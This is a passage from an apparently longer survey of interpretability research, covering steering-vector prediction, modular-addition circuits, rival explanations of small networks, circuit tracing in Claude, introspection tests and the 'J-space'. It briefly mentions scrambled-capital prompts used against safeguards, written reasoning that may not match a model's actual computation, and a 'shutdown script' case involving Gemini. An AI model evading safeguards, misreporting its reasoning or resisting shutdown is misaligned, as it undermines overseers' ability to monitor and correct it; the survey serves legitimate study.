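A developer who could tell in advance which interventions would succeed would have the interventional prediction that control requires. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a simple test. A model's last step turns the stream into probabilities for the next token, and the test applies that step to the stream at an earlier layer, a technique called the *logit lens*. A layer's score is the share of prompts for which the most probable token is already the right answer, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of".

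Billa compared this score with the effect of steering for 24 concepts in five models. For each concept, Billa chose one answer as the target and steered along the difference in average activations between prompts with that answer and prompts with a different answer. The rank correlation between a concept's best score and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91, where 1 means that both rank the concepts in the same order. Scores from a small model also predicted steering in larger ones fairly well, so a developer could screen concepts with less computation.

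In one demonstration, Billa tried to make Gemma-2-2B answer "Paris" to questions about London. At layer 22, where the test score was 0.20, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". At layer 13, where the score was zero, the same method had no effect.

Ordinary probes could not show where steering would work, because they classified the concepts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. The logit lens does better because it tests whether the information is already in a form that the model's last step turns into the right word. Adding a direction in that form raises the word's probability.

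This also limits what the test can predict. The test covers single-token answers, while a developer may care about honesty over a long conversation. Some of the correlation comes from concepts whose score and steering effect were both close to zero. Without these concepts, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though it stayed above 0.8 in the larger ones.

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million whole answers by steering three small models towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis, asking a clarifying question or sounding like a caring friend. Another model judged whether each answer showed the concept and still made sense. Only 11% to 23% did both, depending on the steered model and the method. As the steering got stronger, the answers went from not showing the concept to making no sense. Steering worked in a limited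 range of strengths in between, and that range varied a great deal from one concept to another.

Concepts of surface form, such as capital letters and emojis, were the hardest, with success rates of 7% to 15%. Galeone and colleagues had perfect success with backquotes, but they were choosing between two particular tokens at the point that determines how the model's output begins, and they used those tokens' own output weights. Fan and colleagues used directions learned from 50 examples with the concept and 50 without it, and needed the effect to last for a whole answer. How easily someone can steer a behaviour seems to depend on the method as much as on the behaviour.

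Fan and colleagues also compared probe directions with differences in averages. The difference in averages was better in one model, with a success rate of 19% against the probe's 11%, but the probe was slightly better in the other two. The advantage that Sadeghi and Becker found for the difference in averages therefore does not always hold, though the two experiments used different kinds of probe and different measures of success.

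To forecast the outcome, Fan and colleagues let the steered model write up to six tokens, ran the same tokens through the model without steering, and compared the activations. A classifier then predicted whether the full answer would ignore the concept, succeed or stop making sense. On concepts it hadn't seen in training, it scored about 0.7 on a measure that averages performance over the three outcomes, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about a third at best. This is accurate enough to save a lot of computing time in the search for a suitable steering strength, but not to guarantee the outcome for any single answer. The forecast also can't be made until steering has started.

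Success also depends on how close a model already is to the desired behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards replying that they didn't know the answers to factual questions. Before steering, they asked each question several times to measure how consistently a model repeated its wrong answers. Where the wrong answer kept changing, steering raised the share of "don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points. Where the model gave the same wrong answer nearly every time, which made the error easiest to predict, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. Steering corrected few wrong answers, even when the model had sometimes given the right answer without it, and steering in random directions corrected about as many.

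## Whether a network's behaviour has only one correct explanation

A developer who knew the mechanism behind a behaviour would have a better idea of how to change it. But several proposed mechanisms may fit everything researchers have measured, and they may imply different interventions. Researchers can check most thoroughly for competing explanations in networks small enough to examine completely, and the best understood of these networks do modular addition.

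### Addition on a clock

Modular addition is addition on a circle, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers to add on a circle with 113 positions, where 55 + 71 = 13 (an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). The main network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons in its MLP. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and was not given the rules of addition.

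Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 5 becomes 150 degrees and 9 becomes 270. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with two rules from school trigonometry:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*,

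sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*.

For 150 and 270 degrees, the first rule gives (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer, 2, gets a score of 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, are 30 degrees away and get 0.87.

On a circle with 113 positions, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The network therefore uses several clocks whose hands turn at different speeds, and adds up the scores. If the hand of a second clock moves 150 degrees for each hour, the right answer still scores 1 on that clock, but 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock score −0.87, so their totals fall to zero. The best wrong answers are then 12 o'clock and 4 o'clock, which total 1, while the right answer totals 2. Nanda and colleagues' main network used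 five speeds.

They tested this account by removing parts of the network's computation. According to the account, the final scores should depend on ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five speeds. Removing those directions made the network do worse than guessing, while removing everything else halved its error. A formula that used only the five speeds matched 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and its error was about a fifth of the network's. The rest of the computation therefore seems to have been mostly noise, although 79 of the 512 neurons didn't closely follow a single speed.

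The network's answers alone could not have revealed this mechanism. Early in training, the network memorised its examples, so it answered them all correctly but failed on most other pairs. It began to build the rotation circuit after about 1,400 passes through the data, but didn't answer new pairs well until about 10,000. The finished network gave the same answers to the training examples as the memorising one, but computed them differently.

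Networks that do modular addition also differ from one another. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how random starting weights determine which speeds a network uses. Transformers in earlier work used between three and eight speeds, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), and different training settings led to different circuits. So identical behaviour can have different explanations in different networks. Each network could still have only one correct explanation, so the harder cases are those in which researchers explain the same kind of network differently.

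### Three accounts of networks that combine shuffles

There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing two in a row has the same effect as a single shuffle. These shuffles form a *group*, which is a set of operations that can be combined in this way and undone. Three teams trained networks with one hidden layer to predict the result of combining two members of a group, such as two shuffles.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the rotation account in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). A square grid of numbers, called a matrix, can represent each shuffle, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. Rotations of a clock work the same way, with two-by-two matrices. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network turns both shuffles into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. In support, they found that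 each neuron used only one basic kind of matrix.

Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, noticed that almost every neuron took only a few values. These neurons gave the same value to all the shuffles in a family, which mathematicians call a *coset*. A typical neuron is inactive if the combined shuffle moves a certain card to a certain position, such as card 1 to position 3. When it is active, it makes answers without that move more likely.

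This suggests an algorithm that works by elimination. It would have one such neuron for each of the 25 combinations of card and position, and each neuron would fire whenever the combined shuffle didn't move that card to that position. Any wrong answer puts at least two cards in the wrong place, so at least two neurons would count against it, while none would count against the right answer. This algorithm doesn't involve multiplying matrices, so the two accounts seemed to be competing explanations.

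In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues concluded that both teams had described single neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how neurons that only add numbers and replace negative sums with zero could multiply matrices. The coset account was consistent with many choices of weights, including some that would make the network perform badly.

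Wu and colleagues found a more specific pattern. For shuffles of five cards, the most common kind of matrix acts on five evenly spaced arrows in a four-dimensional space, and each shuffle rearranges the arrows. Every neuron corresponds to a pair of arrows, so a complete circuit needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. They proved that a neuron's response to one of its inputs has this pattern exactly when it has both the matrix property and the coset property. Their account therefore kept the main observation of each earlier one and added the connection between neurons.

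It also explained why networks in the 2023 work learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The less common kind needs at least ten arrows, and so 100 neurons instead of 25.

The revision is still incomplete. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and used their explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each. The proven minimum was close to 100% for roughly half the networks and zero for the rest. Many of the networks with a proven minimum of zero departed from the explanation, for example because some of the 25 pairs were missing. Yet all 100 networks had both properties the earlier teams had found.

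Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the coset account, but on a network where that account could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the account, but results consistent with it were only weak evidence for it.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for six neurons

The disagreement about shuffles mostly disappeared when researchers looked more closely, but other disagreements may not. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how many explanations of one network can pass the field's usual tests.

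Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second isn't, or the reverse. A complete explanation has to identify which steps the network uses and where it carries them out.

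Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in both of the usual orders. In the location-first search, they tried every circuit in the network and then looked for logical steps that its neurons might perform. In the algorithm-first search, they took two ways of computing XOR and looked for groups of neurons that might hold the intermediate results.

| What they searched for | Test | Number that passed |
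|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Computes XOR perfectly after deletion of the rest of the network | 85 |
| Logical steps for the neurons in those circuits | Every neuron's activations fit the step assigned to it | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Locations for the two algorithms | Copying activations from one run into another always changes the output as the algorithm predicts | 159 |

The last test is a strict form of patching, and both algorithms passed it. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations *incompatible* if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. By this definition, most of the explanations that passed were incompatible.

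The tests ruled out almost all the candidates. The network has 18 connections, so there are about 260,000 ways to keep some and delete the others, and only 85 of the resulting circuits passed. The count of 85 overstates the disagreement, because a circuit that works will often still work with a harmless extra connection, and the two versions count separately. But the count of 159 locations doesn't have this problem, because Méloux and colleagues excluded any location that merely narrowed another.

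Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid location, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had the same problem. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Combining any of these with the unchanged earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network.

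### Translations that do the work themselves

To compare an algorithm with a network, a researcher must translate activations into the algorithm's variables. In the XOR experiment, activations in one range might stand for 1 and those in another for 0. The definition of causal abstraction puts no limit on how complicated the translation can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can match any algorithm.

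The earlier example of checking whether a number is even shows how this can happen. Suppose that one activation in a network stores the number itself, say 36. One explanation is that the network finds the last digit, and another is that it divides by two and finds the remainder. A researcher can translate 36 as "the last digit is 6" or as "the remainder is 0". Replacing 36 with 37 changes the last digit to 7 and the remainder to 1, and the network answers "odd", as both explanations predict. Both explanations pass, although the network has computed neither the last digit nor the remainder at this point, and both come from the researcher's translation.

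Most researchers avoid this by allowing only *linear* translations, which read a variable from weighted sums of activations. No weighted sum turns 36 into its last digit, so neither explanation would pass at that point. But any limit on translations assumes something about how networks store information, and a wrong assumption could exclude the true explanation. For example, a single direction along which numbers get steadily larger would miss the circular arrangement in the modular addition network, while a pair of directions for each speed captures it.

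Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Allowing only linear translations makes the test depend on an assumption that may be false, but removing that limit leaves researchers with no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in exchange for a better match. Their proof shows that a perfect match means little unless the researcher also says which translations were allowed. It doesn't show that explanations which pass with linear translations are wrong.

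### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the kind of photograph. The analysis tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests will produce about 500 false alarms.

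*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Its equivalent of the dead fish is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Many of the field's methods have still produced plausible explanations of such networks. Sparse autoencoders have found features that looked meaningful in random transformers, and searches for circuits and algorithms have also succeeded on random networks.

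The paper proposes comparing a trained network with many random ones of the same design. A researcher applies the same method to *B* random networks and counts how many do at least as well as the trained one. If that number is *m*, the probability of such a good result by chance is estimated as

*p* = (1 + *m*)/(1 + *B*).

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, it is about 0.01.

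The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, each time with 100 random networks:

- Probes on the language model BERT detected whether film reviews were positive or negative much better than guessing. But at no layer was the result statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks, though the gap widened in later layers.
- Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, beat the random networks only in BERT's middle layers.
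- Probes on a small model called Pythia-160m estimated where places are on a map. They explained about 45% of the variation in location before the first layer, using only the numbers the model assigns to each token. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model was clearly better than the random ones.

The random networks' scores reflect real information about the reviews. A review containing "terrible" differs from one containing "wonderful" before any layer has processed it, and random layers scramble that difference without destroying it. A probe trained on labelled reviews can then learn which scrambled patterns go with which label. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network learned to work out the label. Only the amount by which a trained network outscores the random ones is evidence of such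 learning.

Comparison with random networks can show that an explanation would fit almost anything, but it can't determine which of two explanations to prefer when both fit the trained network better than random ones. To address this, the paper recommends that researchers state beforehand which questions an explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them, not just the one their method happened to find.

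### When the difference matters

Defenders of current methods can reply that rival explanations may be equivalent for every practical purpose. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same result for every experiment. Engineers can use whichever is more convenient.

Similar disputes arise about networks. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions might activate pathways a network doesn't normally use, so the resulting explanation would misrepresent how it works. Defenders of one such method replied that its explanations were meant to let people predict and manipulate the network, and still did.

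Rival explanations of a network often differ more than the two formulations of mechanics do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two units, *A* and *B*, both copy an input *x* of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone is enough to produce the right output. The table compares the network with three circuits that might explain it, each of which ignores the units outside it.

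| | Ordinary runs | *x* = 0, *A* set to 1 | *x* = 0, *B* set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Output equals *x* | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with *A* only | Output equals *x* | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with *B* only | Output equals *x* | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with *A* and *B* | Output equals *x* | 1 | 1 |

Any of the three circuits is enough to forecast ordinary runs. But if a developer who accepts the circuit containing only *A* deletes *A* to stop a harmful behaviour, the behaviour will continue because *B* is still there. The reply therefore holds for some uses, such as forecasting, but tends to fail when the purpose is control.

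### Choosing the simplest explanation

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the evidence, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed criteria of this kind for interpretability. Simplicity helps to exclude translations as contrived as a lookup table, but Méloux and colleagues found that it couldn't single out one explanation in their networks. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

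In the two-unit network, choosing the simplest circuit gives the wrong answer. The circuits with only *A* and only *B* are equally simple, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either. It would also rule out the larger circuit with both units, which is the only one that predicts both interventions correctly.

A simple explanation can also be wrong about a particular network at a particular stage of training. After 1,000 passes through its training data, Nanda and colleagues' network had memorised the examples. At that point, rotation would have been a much shorter explanation of its correct answers than a list of thousands of sums, but the list would have been more accurate.

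Training gives a better reason to expect simplicity in the finished network. It included *weight decay*, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, and the rotation circuit needed smaller weights than the memorised answers did. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks didn't learn to generalise. Researchers therefore have more reason to prefer simple explanations when they know that training favoured simple mechanisms, but that preference is still only a starting point for further tests.

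### Separating rivals with interventions

Further interventions have the best support of the three remedies. In the two-unit network, setting *A* to 1 and then setting *B* to 1 rules out all but one of the circuits. Each extra test can eliminate explanations that fit all the earlier results, and any explanation that has already failed stays ruled out.

Some of the 45,543 interpretations in the XOR experiment would probably not survive such tests. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another network, and four of these differ only in what the output neuron does. Call the two values it receives *p* and *q*. In these four interpretations *q* is always the opposite of *p* in ordinary runs, so "*q*", "not *p*", "*q* and not *p*" and "*q* or not *p*" all give the same output. They make different predictions if a researcher forces *p* and *q* to be equal:

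| Output neuron computes | *p* = *q* = 1 | *p* = *q* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | 1 | 0 |
| not *p* | 0 | 1 |
| *q* and not *p* | 0 | 0 |
| *q* or not *p* | 1 | 1 |

Two interventions would therefore separate all four interpretations, as long as the output was clearly 0 or 1. If nobody forces the network into these states, the four amount to different descriptions of the same computation.

But interventions don't always leave a single explanation. In the same network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR by copying activations between runs, which eliminated all but four. The 159 locations in their first network had also passed every such test. Other interventions, such as setting activations to values that never occur in ordinary runs, might distinguish between some of the remaining explanations. But a network's response to unnatural activations may reveal little about how it normally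 works.

In a large model, researchers don't know which interventions would distinguish between the remaining explanations, and two pathways may both be active on some inputs but not on others. Researchers also can't search for every circuit that fits the behaviour, since even finding the smallest one can be infeasible.

Nobody knows whether large language models have more rival explanations than these small networks or fewer. The number rose with network size in the XOR experiments, but it fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network of fixed size to compute more logical functions at once, up to four, perhaps because less of the network was then free to duplicate a computation. Language models are far larger and also perform far more tasks, so these two trends suggest opposite answers. Barez and colleagues still list the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open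 problems.

A developer may not need to know which explanation is right. If every explanation that has survived testing predicts that an intervention will stop a harmful behaviour, the developer has some reason to rely on that prediction. If the explanations disagree about what an intervention will do, as they do about deleting *A*, the developer can test that intervention next.

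## How much of a large language model has been explained

Méloux and colleagues could try every circuit in a network with six hidden neurons, but nobody can do this for a large language model. Researchers instead trace how a model produces one answer, or look for a small part of its activations that many tasks depend on. Both approaches have revealed steps that don't appear in the model's own explanations, but they also miss a great deal.

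### Tracing one answer

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's method for finding the steps behind a single output in *Circuit Tracing*. They considered most neurons too tangled to interpret, a view that others now dispute, so they trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, called a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a few features at a time from a large dictionary, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

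The researchers trace an answer as follows:

1. They run the original model on a prompt and record how its attention heads move information between tokens. They keep these attention patterns fixed from then on.
2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder. Wherever its output differs from the real MLP's, they add an *error term* that makes up the difference.
3. They draw a graph that connects the prompt's tokens, the active features and the error terms to the possible outputs.
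4. They delete the parts with the least influence on the output, then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
5. They suppress some of these groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

With the attention patterns fixed, each feature's input is a weighted sum of what comes before it in the graph, and the feature activates if the sum passes its threshold.

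On the chosen prompt, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model because the error terms supply whatever the transcoder misses. Even a transcoder that had learned nothing would match just as well, so the evidence that the explanation is right comes from the size of the error terms and from the interventions in the last step, not from the match.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

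Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes "36+59=". They found several paths that work in parallel. One roughly estimates the answer, using features for numbers near 30 and near 59 to activate features for sums around 92. Another estimates it a little more precisely. A third works out the last digit: features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of endings, which promotes answers ending in 5. The last layers combine the paths to give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

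The model needs the intermediate feature for the pair "6 and 9" because of how a network adds its inputs. Suppose a feature received the two numbers directly and had to activate whenever they summed to 5. Its input for *x* + *y* would be some amount *g*(*x*) from the first number plus some amount *k*(*y*) from the second, so

[*g*(1) + *k*(4)] + [*g*(2) + *k*(3)] = [*g*(1) + *k*(3)] + [*g*(2) + *k*(4)].

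If the feature activates for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are above zero. At least one bracket on the right must also be above zero, so the feature would wrongly activate for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A single step therefore cannot detect a sum in general. The model first has to recognise particular pairs, such as 1 + 4.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of each group of features in the original model:

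| Group reversed | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | The last-digit path weakens, the rough size stays mostly intact, and the answer becomes 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | The last-digit path weakens, and the answer becomes 91 |
| Rough size of either number | The rough-size path weakens, and the last-digit path is unaffected |
| The pair "6 and 9" | The model spreads its answers over a range of about five numbers |

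These results support the claim that the paths are separate. The graph was less useful for predicting exact answers. Using the same digit twice could explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the 91 in the second row, since 6 + 6 ends in 2 and the answer would have been 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such coincidences.

Addition is also an unusually easy case, because a researcher can check a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled the same features from ordinary text, they made numerous mistakes. For example, they thought the feature for the pair "6 and 9" detected any sum ending in 5. Nobody can list every possible case of flattery or refusal, so similar mistakes in labelling those features would be much harder to notice.

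### What the tracing misses

Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs showed only part of the computation. Several measurements give an idea of how much is missing:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| How often an 18-layer test model predicts the same next token with the transcoder in place of its MLPs and no error terms | 50% |
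| Average error in rebuilding the MLP outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Correlation between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing it | 0.72 |

The 50% figure comes from deliberately hard tokens, which the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The match on all text would probably be higher. None of these figures measures how much of the model anyone understands, because a transcoder can rebuild an output accurately using features that nobody can interpret.

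Making a graph small enough to read reduces its coverage further. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 on a measure of how completely it accounted for the important inputs, while a version with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

The method also doesn't explain attention. Given a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier word "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model found that word. Earlier work had explained how small models do this. Some attention heads find a previous occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. Similarly, when Claude answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to features that mark B as correct, but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. Ameisen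 and colleagues found many prompts for which this omission made their graphs essentially useless.

Tracing can also fail on unusual prompts. When the researchers gave Claude a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, it refused, but they couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text and reconstructed the model's activations on this prompt poorly. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often use prompts like this one.

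Despite these gaps, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring the features of language models.

### Asking the model

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong, although asking for one is much easier than tracing the computation. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but it doesn't match the graph of Claude's computation.

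In the school method, the tens depend on the last digits through the carried 1. If Claude used this method, disrupting the last digits should disturb the rest of the sum, but reversing "ends in 6" left the rough-size path mostly intact. The graph doesn't rule out carrying, since some could be hidden in the error terms. It does show that Claude's reply left out the rough estimate, which was a large part of the computation.

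Claude probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to add because that helped it predict the right digits. Nothing in this training forces its explanation to match its method, so the mismatch wasn't necessarily deception. Anthropic raises the same doubt about the reasoning Claude writes out step by step, which may describe the actual steps or may be a plausible argument for an answer it had already reached.

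Some of a model's reports about itself do depend on its internal state. In October 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published experiments in which he told Claude models that he might plant a thought in their activations, and asked whether they noticed one. He added a direction for a concept in some trials and nothing in others. He counted a trial as a success only if the model first said it had noticed something and then named the concept, since a model that had already named the concept could have worked out the answer from its own words.

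Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without a planted thought, it never claimed to notice one. Lindsey also planted concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model didn't start saying yes, so its successes weren't just due to a general tendency to agree.

With these rates, a "yes" is strong evidence of a planted thought, but a "no" is very weak evidence against one. Suppose half of all trials contain a planted thought. The model misses 80% of them, so after a "no" the probability that there was one is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%, only slightly below the initial 50%. Planted thoughts are also artificial, and may be easier or harder to notice than an ordinary step in a calculation.

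### The J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) argues that Claude models can report some of their internal states and not others because they have a small set of representations that they can put into words and use for many tasks. The paper compares this to *global workspace theory*, which holds that the human brain makes a small part of its activity widely available while most of its processing is unconscious.

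To find these representations, they improved on the logit lens, which applies a model's last step to an earlier layer. The logit lens assumes that every layer stores information in the same form as the last one. Gurnee and colleagues instead measured how a small change to the stream *h* at layer *l* and token *t* would change the stream at the last layer, for the same token and every later one. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

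*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*(last layer, token *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, token *t*)], for *t*′ ≥ *t*.

Multiplying a stream by *J*ₗ and then applying the model's last step gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over prompts matters because a direction might lead to the word "spider" in one prompt only for reasons peculiar to that prompt. Directions that remain after averaging tend to make the model produce the word across many contexts, immediately or later. Each word in the vocabulary has one such direction at each layer. The *J-space* contains every pattern made by adding up a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

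The lens often reveals a word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the stream contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The model then answered 6. In 50 such prompts, swapping the unstated intermediate step for a random alternative produced the answer that fit the alternative 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

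A single swap could also change the answers to several questions. After the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original word was weak in the J-space before the swap. In those cases, the model may have used a different representation, or the lens may have found the wrong direction for the word.

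The J-space also helps explain a model's reports of thoughts planted in it. In their version of that experiment, Gurnee and colleagues began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, so the model only had to name the concept. When they switched off the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-space directions between tokens, the model's success rate at naming the concept fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads didn't reduce it. This is good evidence that the reports depend on an identifiable part of the model, though the experiment didn't test whether the model can notice a thought without prompting.

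Removing the strongest J-space directions also made the models' descriptions of their experiences flatter and more mechanical. But their descriptions of other people's experiences changed in the same way, so the change is weak evidence about whether the models experience anything. *J-Space*, an article that reproduces a small example on an open model, likewise concludes that the research neither demonstrates subjective experience nor rules it out.

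### What lies outside the J-space

The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. Anthropic notes that it isn't involved in most of what a language model does, such as speaking fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts.

Gurnee and colleagues showed this by giving the model passages in Spanish and swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space:

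| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space during all four tasks, but only the first two depended on it. To continue the passage, the model must have used information about the language stored outside the J-space. Some information doesn't appear in the J-space until the model has to state it or reason with it. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer.

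How much of a model the J-space explains depends on the measure. Gurnee and colleagues built directions for unspoken steps such as "China" without using the lens, and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part held only 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped that part from affecting the J-space later in the model. Measuring only variation would therefore understate the J-space's importance, while testing only questions like these might overstate it.

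The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. The lists for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack nameable concepts or the lens fails to detect them.

### Written reasoning as evidence

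Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is much easier to study than activations, but its value as evidence depends on whether the model needs it to reach the answer. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing out its reasoning, the text must contain some of the actual work. Otherwise, the text could be wrong or incomplete without affecting the answer.

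Gurnee and colleagues found signs of both. When they removed the strongest J-space directions, Sonnet 4.5 became much worse at solving school maths problems directly, but its performance fell far less when it wrote out its steps. The written steps seem to have replaced some of the J-space's usual work. The larger Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, and 21, then 42, then 49 rose to the top of the lens's output at successively later layers.

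A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down depends less on written reasoning. Written reasoning could therefore become less useful for understanding models as they improve, although training can also change what a model writes. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that written reasoning had become less informative about its GPT-6 Astra model.

A model's written reasoning can still reveal a great deal. In the case of Gemini and the shutdown script, changing the prompt confirmed what the reasoning suggested. Without such a test, a model's clear explanation deserves little trust, because it may be as inaccurate as Claude's account of carrying the 1.

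### Features that depend on the training run

To say what share of a model's features they have found, researchers need to know how many there are. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out that Anthropic judged its largest 2024 dictionary to be far from complete but never defined what a complete set would be. When Ronge and colleagues repeated the main experiments with public SAEs for Llama 3.1, they could find and steer features but had difficulty distinguishing those with similar themes.

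The features also vary from one training run to the next, because an SAE starts from random weights. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the runs shared only about 30% of their features. Some older SAE designs were more consistent.

If the model has a fixed set of real features and each run finds a random sample of them, an overlap of 30% would mean that each run had found about 30% of the set. The true share would probably be lower, because some features are easier to find and would turn up in both runs more often than they would by chance.

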